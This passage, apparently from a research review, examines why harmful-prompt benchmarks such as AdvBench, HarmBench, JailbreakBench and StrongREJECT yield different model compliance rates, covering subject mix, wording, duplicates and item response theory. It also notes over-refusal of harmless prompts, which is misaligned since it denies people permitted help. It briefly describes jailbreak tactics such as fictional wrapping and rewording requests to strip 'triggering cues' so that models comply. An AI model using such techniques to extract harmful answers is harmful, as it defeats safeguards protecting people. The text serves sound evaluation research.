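The order of the sets also depends on the measure, so a claim that one set is "harder" than another should specify the measure used. StrongREJECT has the lowest compliance rate in the table and the lowest refusal rate. Six of its 50 responses were partial answers, and another nine fell into other categories, including responses the grader could not assess. By non-refusal rate, StrongREJECT comes first at 40%, followed by HarmBench at 38% and JailbreakBench at 29%.

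F41LUR3-F1R57 concludes that the choice of prompts affects measured vulnerability as much as the model's properties do. The table can't support this, because it covers only one model.

### When the attack changes too

Much larger gaps are easy to find when something besides the prompts also varies. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim et al., 2025) tested MediPhi, a family of seven small medical models, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the general model they derive from, on harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. For both sets of prompts, GPT-4 scored each response ten times, and the average decided whether it was a refusal, a partial refusal or compliance.

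On JailbreakBench, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate. On WildJailbreak, most of them complied with about 50% of requests, refused only about 20%, and partially refused the remaining 30% or so. Because the target models and judge were the same, the difference could reflect a very large prompt-set effect.

But the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, while the harmful WildJailbreak prompts already have a jailbreak tactic built in, so the comparison changed both the content of the requests and the use of a tactic. A tactic alone can produce a gap this large. When Nguyen and colleagues nested AdvBench requests in a science-fiction story, Llama 2's compliance rose by thirty points. To separate the two effects, Corbeil and colleagues would have needed the WildJailbreak requests without their tactics, or the JailbreakBench requests with the same kind of tactics added.

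*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* reports results on the same two sets that suggest the wrapping matters most. Before safety training, R1-1.5B complied with 74% of JailbreakBench and 74% of WildJailbreak. After training on STAR-1, it complied with 12% of JailbreakBench but 52.4% of WildJailbreak, a gap of about 40 points. Its compliance was similar, at 10.9%, on StrongREJECT, another set of plain requests. Most likely, the training taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests and carried over only partly to disguised ones.

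Two prompt sets can also differ so much that their rates hardly measure the same thing. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but to at most 0.59% of the ToxiGen prompts about any single demographic group. OR-Bench imitates instructions to a chatbot, whereas ToxiGen consists of implicit and explicit hate speech about particular groups. A hateful remark often contains no instruction, so a model can disagree with it or change the subject without refusing or complying.

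In the study of reasoning structure, R1-7B, which appears to be the same DeepSeek model, complied with 78% of JailbreakBench prompts. These figures don't show how much of the difference among 78%, 29.71% and 0.59% comes from the prompts, because the 78% figure comes from a different team and a different panel of judges. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that judgments of harmful compliance varied substantially between the two judge models they used.

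The same judge can score responses differently when its input changes. *SoK* (2025) found that the verdicts of HarmBench's judge on the same saved responses to one attack differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether it received the original request or the altered one. This especially affects comparisons between plain and wrapped prompt sets, because the two inputs are identical for plain prompts and the choice between them changes only the wrapped set's results.

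### The size of the effect, and how firm it is

Each comparison below keeps the target model, attacks and judge the same. Bin Safi calculated the interval for the first comparison. The other intervals come from applying the formula above to the published rates.

| Source | Target model | Measure | Higher and lower rate | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Safi | Qwen2.5-7B | Non-refusal under nine attacks | MaliciousInstruct 58.1%, AdvBench 42.8% | 15.4 (8.2 to 22.6) |
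| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | Gemini 3 Flash | Refusal of direct requests | StrongREJECT 94.9%, HarmBench 82.2% | 12.7 (6.8 to 18.6) |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | GPT-5 mini | Refusal of direct requests | StrongREJECT 97.4%, JailbreakBench 91.8% | 5.6 (−0.1 to 11.3) |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | Haiku 4.5 | Refusal of direct requests | HarmBench 98.4%, JailbreakBench 95.9% | 2.5 (−1.8 to 6.8) |
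| *Reasoning Structure Matters* | R1-1.5B | Compliance with direct requests | JailbreakBench 74.0%, StrongREJECT 65.8% | 8.2 (−1.9 to 18.3) |
| *Reasoning Structure Matters* | R1-32B | Compliance with direct requests | StrongREJECT 81.2%, JailbreakBench 73.0% | 8.2 (−1.5 to 17.9) |
| F41LUR3-F1R57 | Llama 3.2 3B | Compliance | HarmBench 23%, JailbreakBench 13% | 10.0 (−0.6 to 20.6) |

In these cases, changing from one well-known set of harmful prompts to another moved the rate by about 2 to 15 points, and by less where a model refused nearly everything. This range comes from a handful of models and five prompt sets, so other comparisons could exceed 15 points. Haiku 4.5's results on harmless prompts show that a much larger effect is possible when one set consists of prompts that are difficult for models.

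Five of the seven intervals include zero, but there may still be an effect in those cases, because samples this small could detect only a large one. Beyer and colleagues list small datasets among the main sources of noise in safety evaluation, and here the smaller prompt set limits the precision however large the other one is. JailbreakBench's 100 prompts alone contribute about ±10 points of uncertainty when the rate is near 50%.

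The two intervals that exclude zero also need some caution. Bin Safi's gap is no longer clearly different from zero after adjusting for topic, and it measures non-refusal, which appears to have moved more than compliance. The Gemini 3 Flash gap is the widest of three pairs for that model, each prompt got a single response, and Google's filters may have removed a few of the refusals. It is reasonable to believe that the choice of prompt set can move the rate by around ten points, since four separate teams found gaps of roughly that size with different models and judges. The evidence does not yet show how large the effect is for a particular pair of sets, or which set will give the higher rate on a model that nobody has tested on both.

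## Why do two sets of harmful prompts give different rates?

Two prompt sets can differ in the subjects they cover, how they word requests, the share of requests that are really harmful, and the number of near copies they contain. Any one of these could produce gaps as large as those Bin Safi and other researchers measured. These differences often occur together, so researchers can rarely tell how much of a particular gap each one explains.

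### Models refuse some subjects far more than others

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models respond to 200 harmful prompts, 132 from SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sorted the prompts into the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-screening model, and dropped any that did not count as unsafe. GPT-5.5 labelled the replies, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 95% of a test sample.

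The models failed to give users what they wanted for 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% about sex-related crimes, but for only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. The other 53% can't all be read as full compliance, because Li and colleagues counted partial compliance separately and set aside requests that a provider's filter had blocked. Blocked requests were only 2% of the total, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference between categories.

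Compliance varied more between categories, with a spread of 48 points, than between models, where overall compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. Each category has only about 14 prompts on average, so the individual rates are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, using narrower categories and older models. Across 56 models, average compliance was between 9% and 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, whereas most models readily gave legal advice. The two studies aren't fully independent, since about two thirds of Li and colleagues' prompts came from SORRY-Bench, the benchmark Xie and colleagues created.

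A model's overall compliance rate depends on the mix of subjects in the prompt set, because the model complies with requests on some subjects more often than others. Suppose a model complies with 60% of advice requests and 10% of violent ones. On a set that is 70% advice and 30% violence, its rate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45%. On a set with the opposite mix, it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25%.

Suppose a model complies with 60% of requests on one subject and 10% on another. If the first subject makes up 70% of one prompt set and 30% of the other, and the second subject makes up the rest, the model's overall rates on the two sets differ by (0.7 − 0.3) × (60 − 10) = 20 points. A single narrow category can't change the overall rate much, because its share is small in both sets. Fraud makes up a tenth of JBB-Behaviors and about 2% of SORRY-Bench. Even if a model complied with fraud requests 50 points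 more often than with everything else, that difference in shares would change its overall rate by only about four points.

The effect is larger when two sets differ in many categories. In SORRY-Bench, 200 of the 440 prompts ask for potentially inappropriate content or unqualified advice. If a model complied with half of those and 10% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 28%. On a set without such categories, its rate would be 10%.

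The effect also depends on the model. Xie and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 and 2.1 refused almost every request in the 24 categories about hate speech and crime. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in the five advice categories. Adding advice requests to a set would lower the compliance rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash and raise that of most other models in the study.

### What remains after reweighting the subjects

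Researchers can remove the effect of subject mix with direct standardisation, the method behind Bin Safi's adjustment for topic. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages. For each set, the calculation is:

standardised rate = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Here rₖ is the compliance rate for subject k in a given set, and wₖ is that subject's weight in the common mix. The weights add up to 1.

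In the example above, standardisation would remove the gap completely. Now suppose the model complies with only 40% of the advice requests in the second set, because they are harder to get answers to.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice requests answered | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Violent requests answered | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Overall rate | 45% | 19% |
| Rate with equal weights | 35% | 25% |

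The raw gap is 26 points. Weighting the two subjects equally reduces it to 10 points, so the difference in subject mix accounts for the other 16. The remaining gap comes entirely from the advice requests, and the researcher would have to look at those to find out why the model answers more of them in set A.

The remaining gap depends on which mix of prompts is applied to both sets. It would be 14 points with set A's mix (70% advice) and 6 points with set B's (30% advice). No single mix is correct for all purposes, so a researcher who reports a standardised gap should also report the weights.

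Standardisation works only for subjects that both sets cover. If one set has no requests about self-harm, the researcher has to leave that subject out or guess the missing rate. The categories also have to be narrow enough to hold similar requests in both sets. "Illegal activities" might be mostly tax fraud in one set and mostly drug use in another, and giving the category the same weight in both would not remove that difference.

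Chouldechova and colleagues raise a deeper problem with category rates, which is that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of prompts across kinds of harm. They compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If a set's advice prompts are mild and its violent ones extreme, the rates will differ by more than the category alone would explain. The 95% and 47% figures therefore depend on the prompts Li and colleagues chose as well as on the categories.

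### Question form and alarming words

Sets also differ in wording, since some contain only instructions and others include questions. To test the effect of wording, Xie and colleagues sent eight models both the original SORRY-Bench prompts and the reworded versions. The subjects stayed the same, so they can't explain any change in the rate. The table gives compliance with the original prompts and the change in percentage points for three of the rewording styles.

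| Model | Instructions | Questions | Slang | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | +13 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +16 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 | 0 | +8 |

Six of the eight models complied less often with questions than with instructions, but for three of those the drop was only one point, or about four prompts. Changes that small could easily be chance, especially since most models answered at a temperature of 0.7. The drops of 8 to 13 points for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat are less likely to be chance.

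Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Slang had a less consistent effect, raising compliance by 12 points in GPT-4o but lowering it by 11 in Mistral. Prompts written by specialists might therefore give higher rates than prompts in which lay people ask for the same things. These are older models, though, and newer ones may react differently.

The use of questions as prompts probably does not explain the gap that Bin Safi found. MaliciousInstruct, which includes questions, had a higher non-refusal rate than AdvBench, which has none, and this is the opposite of what we would expect from Xie and colleagues' results. But Bin Safi put every request inside an attack, and the attack may affect the model's response more than the original form of the request does.

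The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer prompts usually also have more detail or context. Souly and colleagues' duplicate filter favoured longer prompts, so the prompts that StrongREJECT took from older sets may be longer than average. It is unclear whether that makes a model more or less likely to comply.

Many standard prompts also make the user's bad intentions obvious. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Some of the words, such as "steal", are alarming on their own, while others become alarming only in combination. For example, the words in "without getting caught" are neutral, but in a harmful request the phrase makes it clear that the user wants to evade detection.

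Golchin and Wetter call these expressions triggering cues. They argue that a model might refuse such prompts because it has learned to react to the cues, in which case a low compliance rate would overstate how well it recognises harmful aims. When they reworded the prompts to remove the cues while trying to preserve the intent, models that had refused almost all of the originals answered most of the new versions. The rewording changed more than the cues, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the cues alone.

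Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as those in XSTest. These requests have no harmful aim to recognise, which suggests that alarming words themselves have some effect. A prompt set that states its harmful purposes openly will therefore probably give a lower compliance rate than one that describes the same purposes in neutral terms.

This explanation is less certain for gaps between the standard sets. Before any rewording, the average success rate over ten models was 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter pooled the two sets when they counted words, so their lists can't show whether AdvBench has the lower rate because its prompts are more alarming.

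### Requests that are not harmful

A set also gives a higher rate if it includes requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones. If 5% of the requests in a set are harmless, the measured rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. If 25% are harmless, it is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. The second rate is about twice the first, although the model complies with harmful requests at the same rate in both cases.

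For a large comparison of attacks, Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Chouldechova and colleagues audited these 160 prompts. The compliance rates that Chu and colleagues reported for direct requests, from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, include answers to many innocuous prompts. One asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid a model from explaining that.

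Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten political prompts a clear violation if answered, seven borderline and two acceptable. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Many of the borderline prompts asked for campaign help in such general terms that a model could answer without producing anything the policy prohibited.

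They also reviewed the ten answers from Llama 3 that Chu and colleagues had published as examples. Llama 3 refused one prompt, asked for more information on three, and gave some content in response to the other six, much of it generic. The compliance rate would be 60% if a judge counted any content as compliance, and 90% if it counted everything except a refusal. But the prompt that Llama 3 refused was the only one of the ten that would clearly have led to a violation.

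Chu and colleagues concluded that attacks succeeded most often on political activities, at over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this misleading, and their case is convincing for that category. They did not classify the other 150 prompts individually, so their audit can't provide a corrected rate for the whole set.

What counts as a harmful request can also change after a prompt set is published. Xie and colleagues report that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult topics, whereas GPT-4o answers most of them. By then, OpenAI had published rules that permit such discussion but not erotica, and GPT-4o refused every request in the category for sexually explicit content. The rise in compliance with requests for adult advice therefore reflects a decision by OpenAI and should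 not be counted as a weaker defence against misuse.

Harmless requests in a prompt set can make compliance seem to depend on subject. If they are concentrated in one category, that category will have a high compliance rate, and reweighting the categories will appear to explain part of the gap between two sets. The calculation would be correct but the explanation incomplete, since the model may be answering those prompts because they are acceptable. Researchers have to read the prompts to tell whether the high rate comes from the subject or from harmless requests.

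### Ambiguous and repeated requests

Some prompts leave it unclear what the user wants. Most of the political prompts in the audited set begin with "Can you" or "Could you". The user might be asking whether the model can do a task, asking for help with it, or asking the model to do it. A model that replies "yes" and requests more details has answered the question about its ability but hasn't done the task. Whether that counts as compliance depends on how the judge interprets the prompt.

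Missing context can have the same result. One prompt for campaign materials aimed at different demographic groups leaves out that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. If the judge is given the prompt's political category, it may record help with marketing as a violation. The rate for a set with many such prompts depends heavily on how the judge interprets them.

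Ambiguity may also explain part of the difference in compliance between questions and instructions. When a researcher turns an instruction into a question, the model may interpret the question as a request for information about the task. If so, a drop in compliance doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more cautious.

Repeated requests cause a different problem because each copy counts separately in the average. In a set of 100 prompts, one request might appear 20 times in slightly different words, while the other 80 requests are distinct. A model that complies with 24 of those 80 has a compliance rate of 24% if it refuses all 20 versions of the repeated request and 44% if it complies with all of them. With only one version of each request, the rates would be 24/81 and 25/81, or about 30% and 31%.

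The repetition in AdvBench extends beyond its two dozen bomb requests. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts and found that more than 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to at least one other at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99.

The amount of duplication depends strongly on the threshold. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique. Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that almost 94% of the problems were unique at that threshold. HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the problems in the matching GSM8K sample.

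The comparison with mathematics isn't entirely fair. Short harmful instructions share vocabulary and structure, so two prompts with different aims might still get a high similarity score. At 0.85, some of the "duplicates" may be distinct requests. The result at 0.99 is more reliable, and over 11% of the 520 prompts (at least 58) count as duplicates at that threshold.

Repeated requests can raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the model complies with them. They also make chance differences between sets larger than one would expect from the number of prompts, because 20 versions of one request provide little more information than one version does. Nguyen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using a 50-prompt version of AdvBench that earlier researchers had adopted to remove duplicates.

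Two sets with equally good prompts can also give different rates if a developer has trained the model on one published set but not the other.

### Is it an error if the sets measure different things?

Most of these differences may not be errors. StrongREJECT covers harms that five providers all prohibit, while SORRY-Bench deliberately includes requests that some developers allow. A model can refuse more of the first kind than the second, so there is no reason to expect the same rate on both sets.

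This is correct for claims about the sets themselves. In the standardisation example, the model complied with 45 of the 100 requests in set A and 19 of the 100 in set B, and both results are true. Chouldechova and colleagues call such claims descriptive, and how the prompts were chosen can't make them false.

A difference in rates is not a problem when the two sets represent different populations of prompts and the researcher says so. A company that offers a medical chatbot may care mainly about unqualified advice, while a company that sells access to a general-purpose model may care more about weapons and fraud. The two companies need different sets, and a disagreement between their results would not by itself make either result wrong.

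Even a comparison between subjects can be sound. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of prompts that follow the distribution of harmful requests that a deployed system receives. If the system complied with 30% of harmful requests about one subject and 10% about another, the difference would show how its behaviour varies in practice. The same percentages would not support that conclusion if dataset creators had picked the prompts by rules of thumb.

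A prompt set is still flawed if it doesn't measure what its creators intended. Chu and colleagues wanted prompts that violate providers' policies, so a harmless question about dating apps is a fault in their set, whatever other sets contain. Accidental duplicates are also a fault because they give some requests extra weight. A set's subject mix and wording aren't necessarily faults, since a researcher can have good reasons to test mainly advice requests or only direct instructions.

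The objection also fails when papers use different sets to make the same general claim. Suppose one paper tests a model on set A and reports that it complies with 45% of harmful requests in general, while another tests it on set B and reports 19%. They can't both be right. Whatever the true rate is, at least one figure is off by 13 percentage points or more. The sets' different purposes could justify the different figures, but only if each paper narrowed its claim to match.

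Claims about defences can go too far in the same way. If a defence reduces compliance on AdvBench from 20% to 2%, that shows the model now refuses far more of AdvBench's requests. Showing that it refuses far more harmful requests of every kind would require results on questions, requests in technical language, and requests whose harmful purpose isn't explicit.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that AdvBench and HarmBench fail to represent how real attackers behave. Their word lists and similarity scores are good evidence that many of the prompts are blunt and repetitive. Measuring how far the prompts differ from real attacks would also require the same word counts and similarity scores for a sample of requests that attackers actually sent.

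## Why are models near the refusal boundary affected most?

The same change of prompts can move one model's compliance rate by several points and barely affect another's. Its effect on a single model can also differ before and after training. One kind of safety training shrank R1-14B's compliance gap between JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT from about eight points to less than one, with the prompts unchanged, because it moved the model away from its refusal boundary, the region of requests where it is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

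Models near the refusal boundary are affected most when the change in compliance is measured in percentage points, but not in every other unit. A standard statistical model from educational testing explains why.

### A model of refusal from educational testing

Item response theory is a family of methods for separating a student's ability from the difficulty of each exam question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treated language models as the students, prompts as the questions and safe responses as the correct answers. It applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) did the same for six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each.

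Both teams used the two-parameter logistic model:

P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is the prompt's discrimination. A safe response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Difficulty is therefore how safe a model must be before it refuses the prompt more often than not, so even fairly safe models answer a "difficult" prompt. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of refusal rises as θ passes b.

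a(θ − b) is the log-odds of a safe response, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), measured in logits. A refusal rate of 50% corresponds to 0 logits, 73% to 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3, so each further logit adds fewer percentage points.

P can describe even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For such a model, P is better understood as the share of similar prompts that it refuses. This reading fits the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who collected only one response per prompt from each model, at temperature zero. If 100 prompts all have the same difficulty and discrimination, and P is 80%, the model should refuse about 80 of them.

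The slope of the curve gives the effect of a small change in difficulty. Write z for a(θ − b). The derivative of 1/(1 + e^−z) with respect to z is e^−z/(1 + e^−z)², which equals P(1 − P). Multiplying by a gives

slope = a·P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is how fast P rises as the model gets safer, and how fast it falls as the prompt gets more difficult. It is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.0475 when P is 5% or 95%, and 0.0099 when P is 1% or 99%. The same small change in difficulty therefore moves P about 25 times as far when P is 50% as when it is 1%.

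The slope depends on a prompt's discrimination, a, as well as on how close the model is to the refusal boundary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varies roughly tenfold within every benchmark they fitted. A prompt with a = 2 that a model refuses 90% of the time has a slope of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, which is steeper than the 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of a prompt with a = 0.5 right at the boundary.

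### Prompts that are one logit easier

Suppose a researcher replaces every prompt in a set with one that is a logit easier to get an answer to. This multiplies the odds of compliance by e, about 2.72. At a compliance rate of 50% the odds are 1, so they become 2.72, and the new rate is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The table shows the result for other starting rates.

| Compliance before | Compliance after | Change in points | Ratio of new rate to old |
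|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | +1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | +20.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 91.6% | +11.6 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | +3.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 | 1.0 |

The changes are not symmetrical around 50%, because one logit is a large step and a model that starts at 20% passes through the steep part of the curve as its compliance rises. The largest increase one logit can produce is from 37.8% to 62.2%.

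Two standard sets can realistically differ by one logit. Bin Safi's 15-point gap in non-refusal between MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench is 0.62 logits. Claude Haiku 4.5's non-refusal rate was 4.1% on JailbreakBench and 1.6% on HarmBench, a gap of 2.5 points, or about one logit. The Haiku estimate is very imprecise, since it rests on four non-refusals on JailbreakBench and three on HarmBench, but it shows that a gap can be much smaller than another in points and still be larger in logits.

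### Points and ratios give opposite answers

The claim that prompt choice affects models near the refusal boundary most is true only on some scales. Compliance rates near 50% change most in percentage points, but low rates change most in relative terms. A one-logit increase nearly triples a 1% rate but multiplies a 50% rate by less than 1.5.

The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are the right unit for the number of harmful answers. If a service receives a million harmful requests, a rise in compliance from 1% to 2.7% means about 17,000 more answers, while a rise from 50% to 73% means about 230,000 more. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is twice as safe as the old one needs the ratio. For that developer, a prompt set that turns 1% into 2.7% has a large effect because it nearly triples the measured rate, even though the difference is only 1.7 percentage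 points.

The size of a relative change depends on whether it is calculated from refusals or from compliance. If a model complies with 99% of requests, a one-logit step toward compliance cuts its refusal rate by more than half, from 1% to about 0.4%, but raises its compliance rate only from 99% to about 99.6%. The same step multiplies the odds of compliance by about 2.72 at every starting rate, so on the odds scale the logistic model predicts no special effect at the boundary.

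Spagliardi and colleagues show that models with similar percentages near the ends of the scale can differ widely in estimated safety, θ. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that score 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units of θ apart. Their scores differ by only 4.2 percentage points, but the first gives about 43 unsafe responses and the second gives one. The safer model's estimate is fragile, however, because one or two errors by the judge would double or triple its count of unsafe responses.

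### Two models that both comply half the time

A model can have a compliance rate of 50% without being near its refusal boundary on any prompt. Suppose Model A always complies with half of the prompts in a set and never complies with the other half, while Model B has a 50% chance of complying each time it receives any of the prompts. If each prompt gets one response, both models will have a compliance rate of about 50%, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

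To separate the two cases, let pᵢ be the chance that a model complies with prompt i when a researcher sends it again under the same settings, and let p be the average of these chances over the set. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the average variance within prompts. The formula holds because, by the definition of variance, the average of pᵢ² is p² plus the variance between prompts, so the average of pᵢ − pᵢ² is p − p² minus that variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split for evaluations in general and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

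For both models, p(1 − p) is 0.25. All of it lies between prompts for Model A and within prompts for Model B.

Suppose Model A has a 1% chance of complying with each prompt in one half of the set and a 99% chance with each prompt in the other half, which is almost the same as never and always. If these chances follow the logistic curve, making every prompt one logit easier raises them to 2.7% and 99.6%, and the overall rate goes from 50% to only 51.2%. The same change raises Model B's overall rate from 50% to 73%. A uniform change in difficulty therefore has a large effect only when the variance within prompts is large.

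Model A's compliance rate still depends on which prompts a researcher picks. If 60% of the prompts in another set are the kind it answers and the rest are the kind it refuses, its rate rises by ten points. Model B's rate would not change, because it is equally likely to answer every prompt.

The two parts add up to p(1 − p), so at a middling rate at least one of them must be large, but the rate alone doesn't show which. When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, both parts must be small, which is a more general reason why small changes to a prompt set matter less for models that refuse nearly everything. This applies only to sets with a similar mix of prompts, though. A model that refuses 99% of one set might answer most of a set on another topic.

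Real models fall between these extremes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes an experiment with 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. GPT-5.6 sol answered 58.8% of them on average over ten direct attempts each. It answered 26 of the questions every time and the other 34 about 27% of the time on average. If the model would always answer those 26, differences between questions account for more than half of the variance in whether it answers. So although its average is close to 50%, a large share of the questions are far from its refusal boundary.

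### What repeated sampling can reduce

The split has a practical use, because asking again reduces only one of the two parts. If a researcher samples n prompts from a larger population and collects K responses to each, the standard error of the compliance rate is

√((variance between prompts + average variance within prompts/K)/n)

With 100 prompts and one response to each, the standard error is 5 points for both Model A and Model B. With ten responses to each prompt, it falls to 1.6 points for Model B and stays at 5 for Model A. Model A would repeat its first answer to each prompt, so the researcher would need more prompts to reduce the error.

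*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case in between, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Collecting two responses per question reduces the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. The paper also warns against pooling all the responses as if they were independent. For Model A, treating ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 5.

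The experiment with 60 questions shows the same limit in practice. It tested whether a model becomes more willing to grant a small request after refusing a larger one, so it estimated a change in compliance. For Claude Opus 5, adding questions narrowed the margin of error more than adding attempts did. Going from ten questions to 60, with ten attempts each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points, while going from one attempt per question to ten narrowed it from 12.9 to 8.6.

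Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variance within prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the same prompts were sent to the same model again at that setting. Grouping requests differently changes the order in which a computer adds numbers. This can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs. The judge's verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but the changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

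*The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single response gives the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses to each. The overall rate can be off by much less than 7.6 points, because errors that make some prompts look safer than they are can mostly cancel errors that make others look less safe, as they did in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. The errors are more serious for a researcher who wants to know which particular prompts a model answers.

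### One average, different patterns

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows most clearly that the same average can hide different patterns. They sent the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts, without any attack, to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using 49 combinations of settings plus two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. For each prompt and combination, they collected 49 responses and estimated the chance of compliance as the share their judge counted as successful.

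The 13B model's average chance of answering a prompt stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The chances for individual prompts changed much more. As the temperature rose, the model became less likely to answer many of the prompts it had been answering, and more prompts went from almost no chance of an answer to a small one.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as an increase in the entropy of the per-prompt chances, meaning that the chances took a wider variety of values. This is almost the opposite of an increase in the variance between prompts. When a model always repeats its answers, every chance is 0 or 1, and with an average of 20% the variance between prompts is 0.16, the highest possible for that average. If some chances then move to values in between while the average stays the same, part of that 0.16 becomes variance within prompts.

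A higher temperature can change other measures of compliance even when the average stays the same. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 prompts and never answers the other 80, so it complies with 20% of them however many times each is tried. At a higher temperature, the chance of an answer falls to 92% for the 20 prompts and rises to 2% for the other 80, which keeps the average at 20%. But a prompt with a 2% chance gets at least one answer in 49 attempts about 63% of the time, so the share of prompts that the model answers at least once rises from 20% to about 70%.

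Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar rise in the share of prompts with at least one success. They also found it on the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote. At a temperature of 2.0, Llama 2 7B answered 83% of those prompts at least once in 50 attempts.

The average doesn't always stay steady, and it rose more clearly with temperature for Llama 2 7B than for the 13B model. The experiment also didn't compare two prompt sets, so it can't show that prompt choice has its largest effect near the refusal boundary. It does show that a single compliance rate doesn't reliably indicate how many of a model's decisions are close to that boundary.

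A prompt that sometimes gets an answer isn't necessarily near the boundary. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each AdvBench request 100 times, at least half of the requests succeeded at least once by all three scoring methods. A prompt with only a 0.7% chance of an answer on each attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about half the time. Such a prompt is almost five logits from the boundary.

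### How many prompts have mixed outcomes?

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives counts for six recent models. The study sent each model every benchmark prompt once. It then sent each refused prompt to the same model four more times, except for prompts from the harmful sets. A prompt stayed in the count if the two judges agreed on at least three of the four responses. An outcome was mixed if the model refused at least once and answered at least once.

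| Model | Prompts in the count | Mixed outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 462 | 9 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 | 9.0% |
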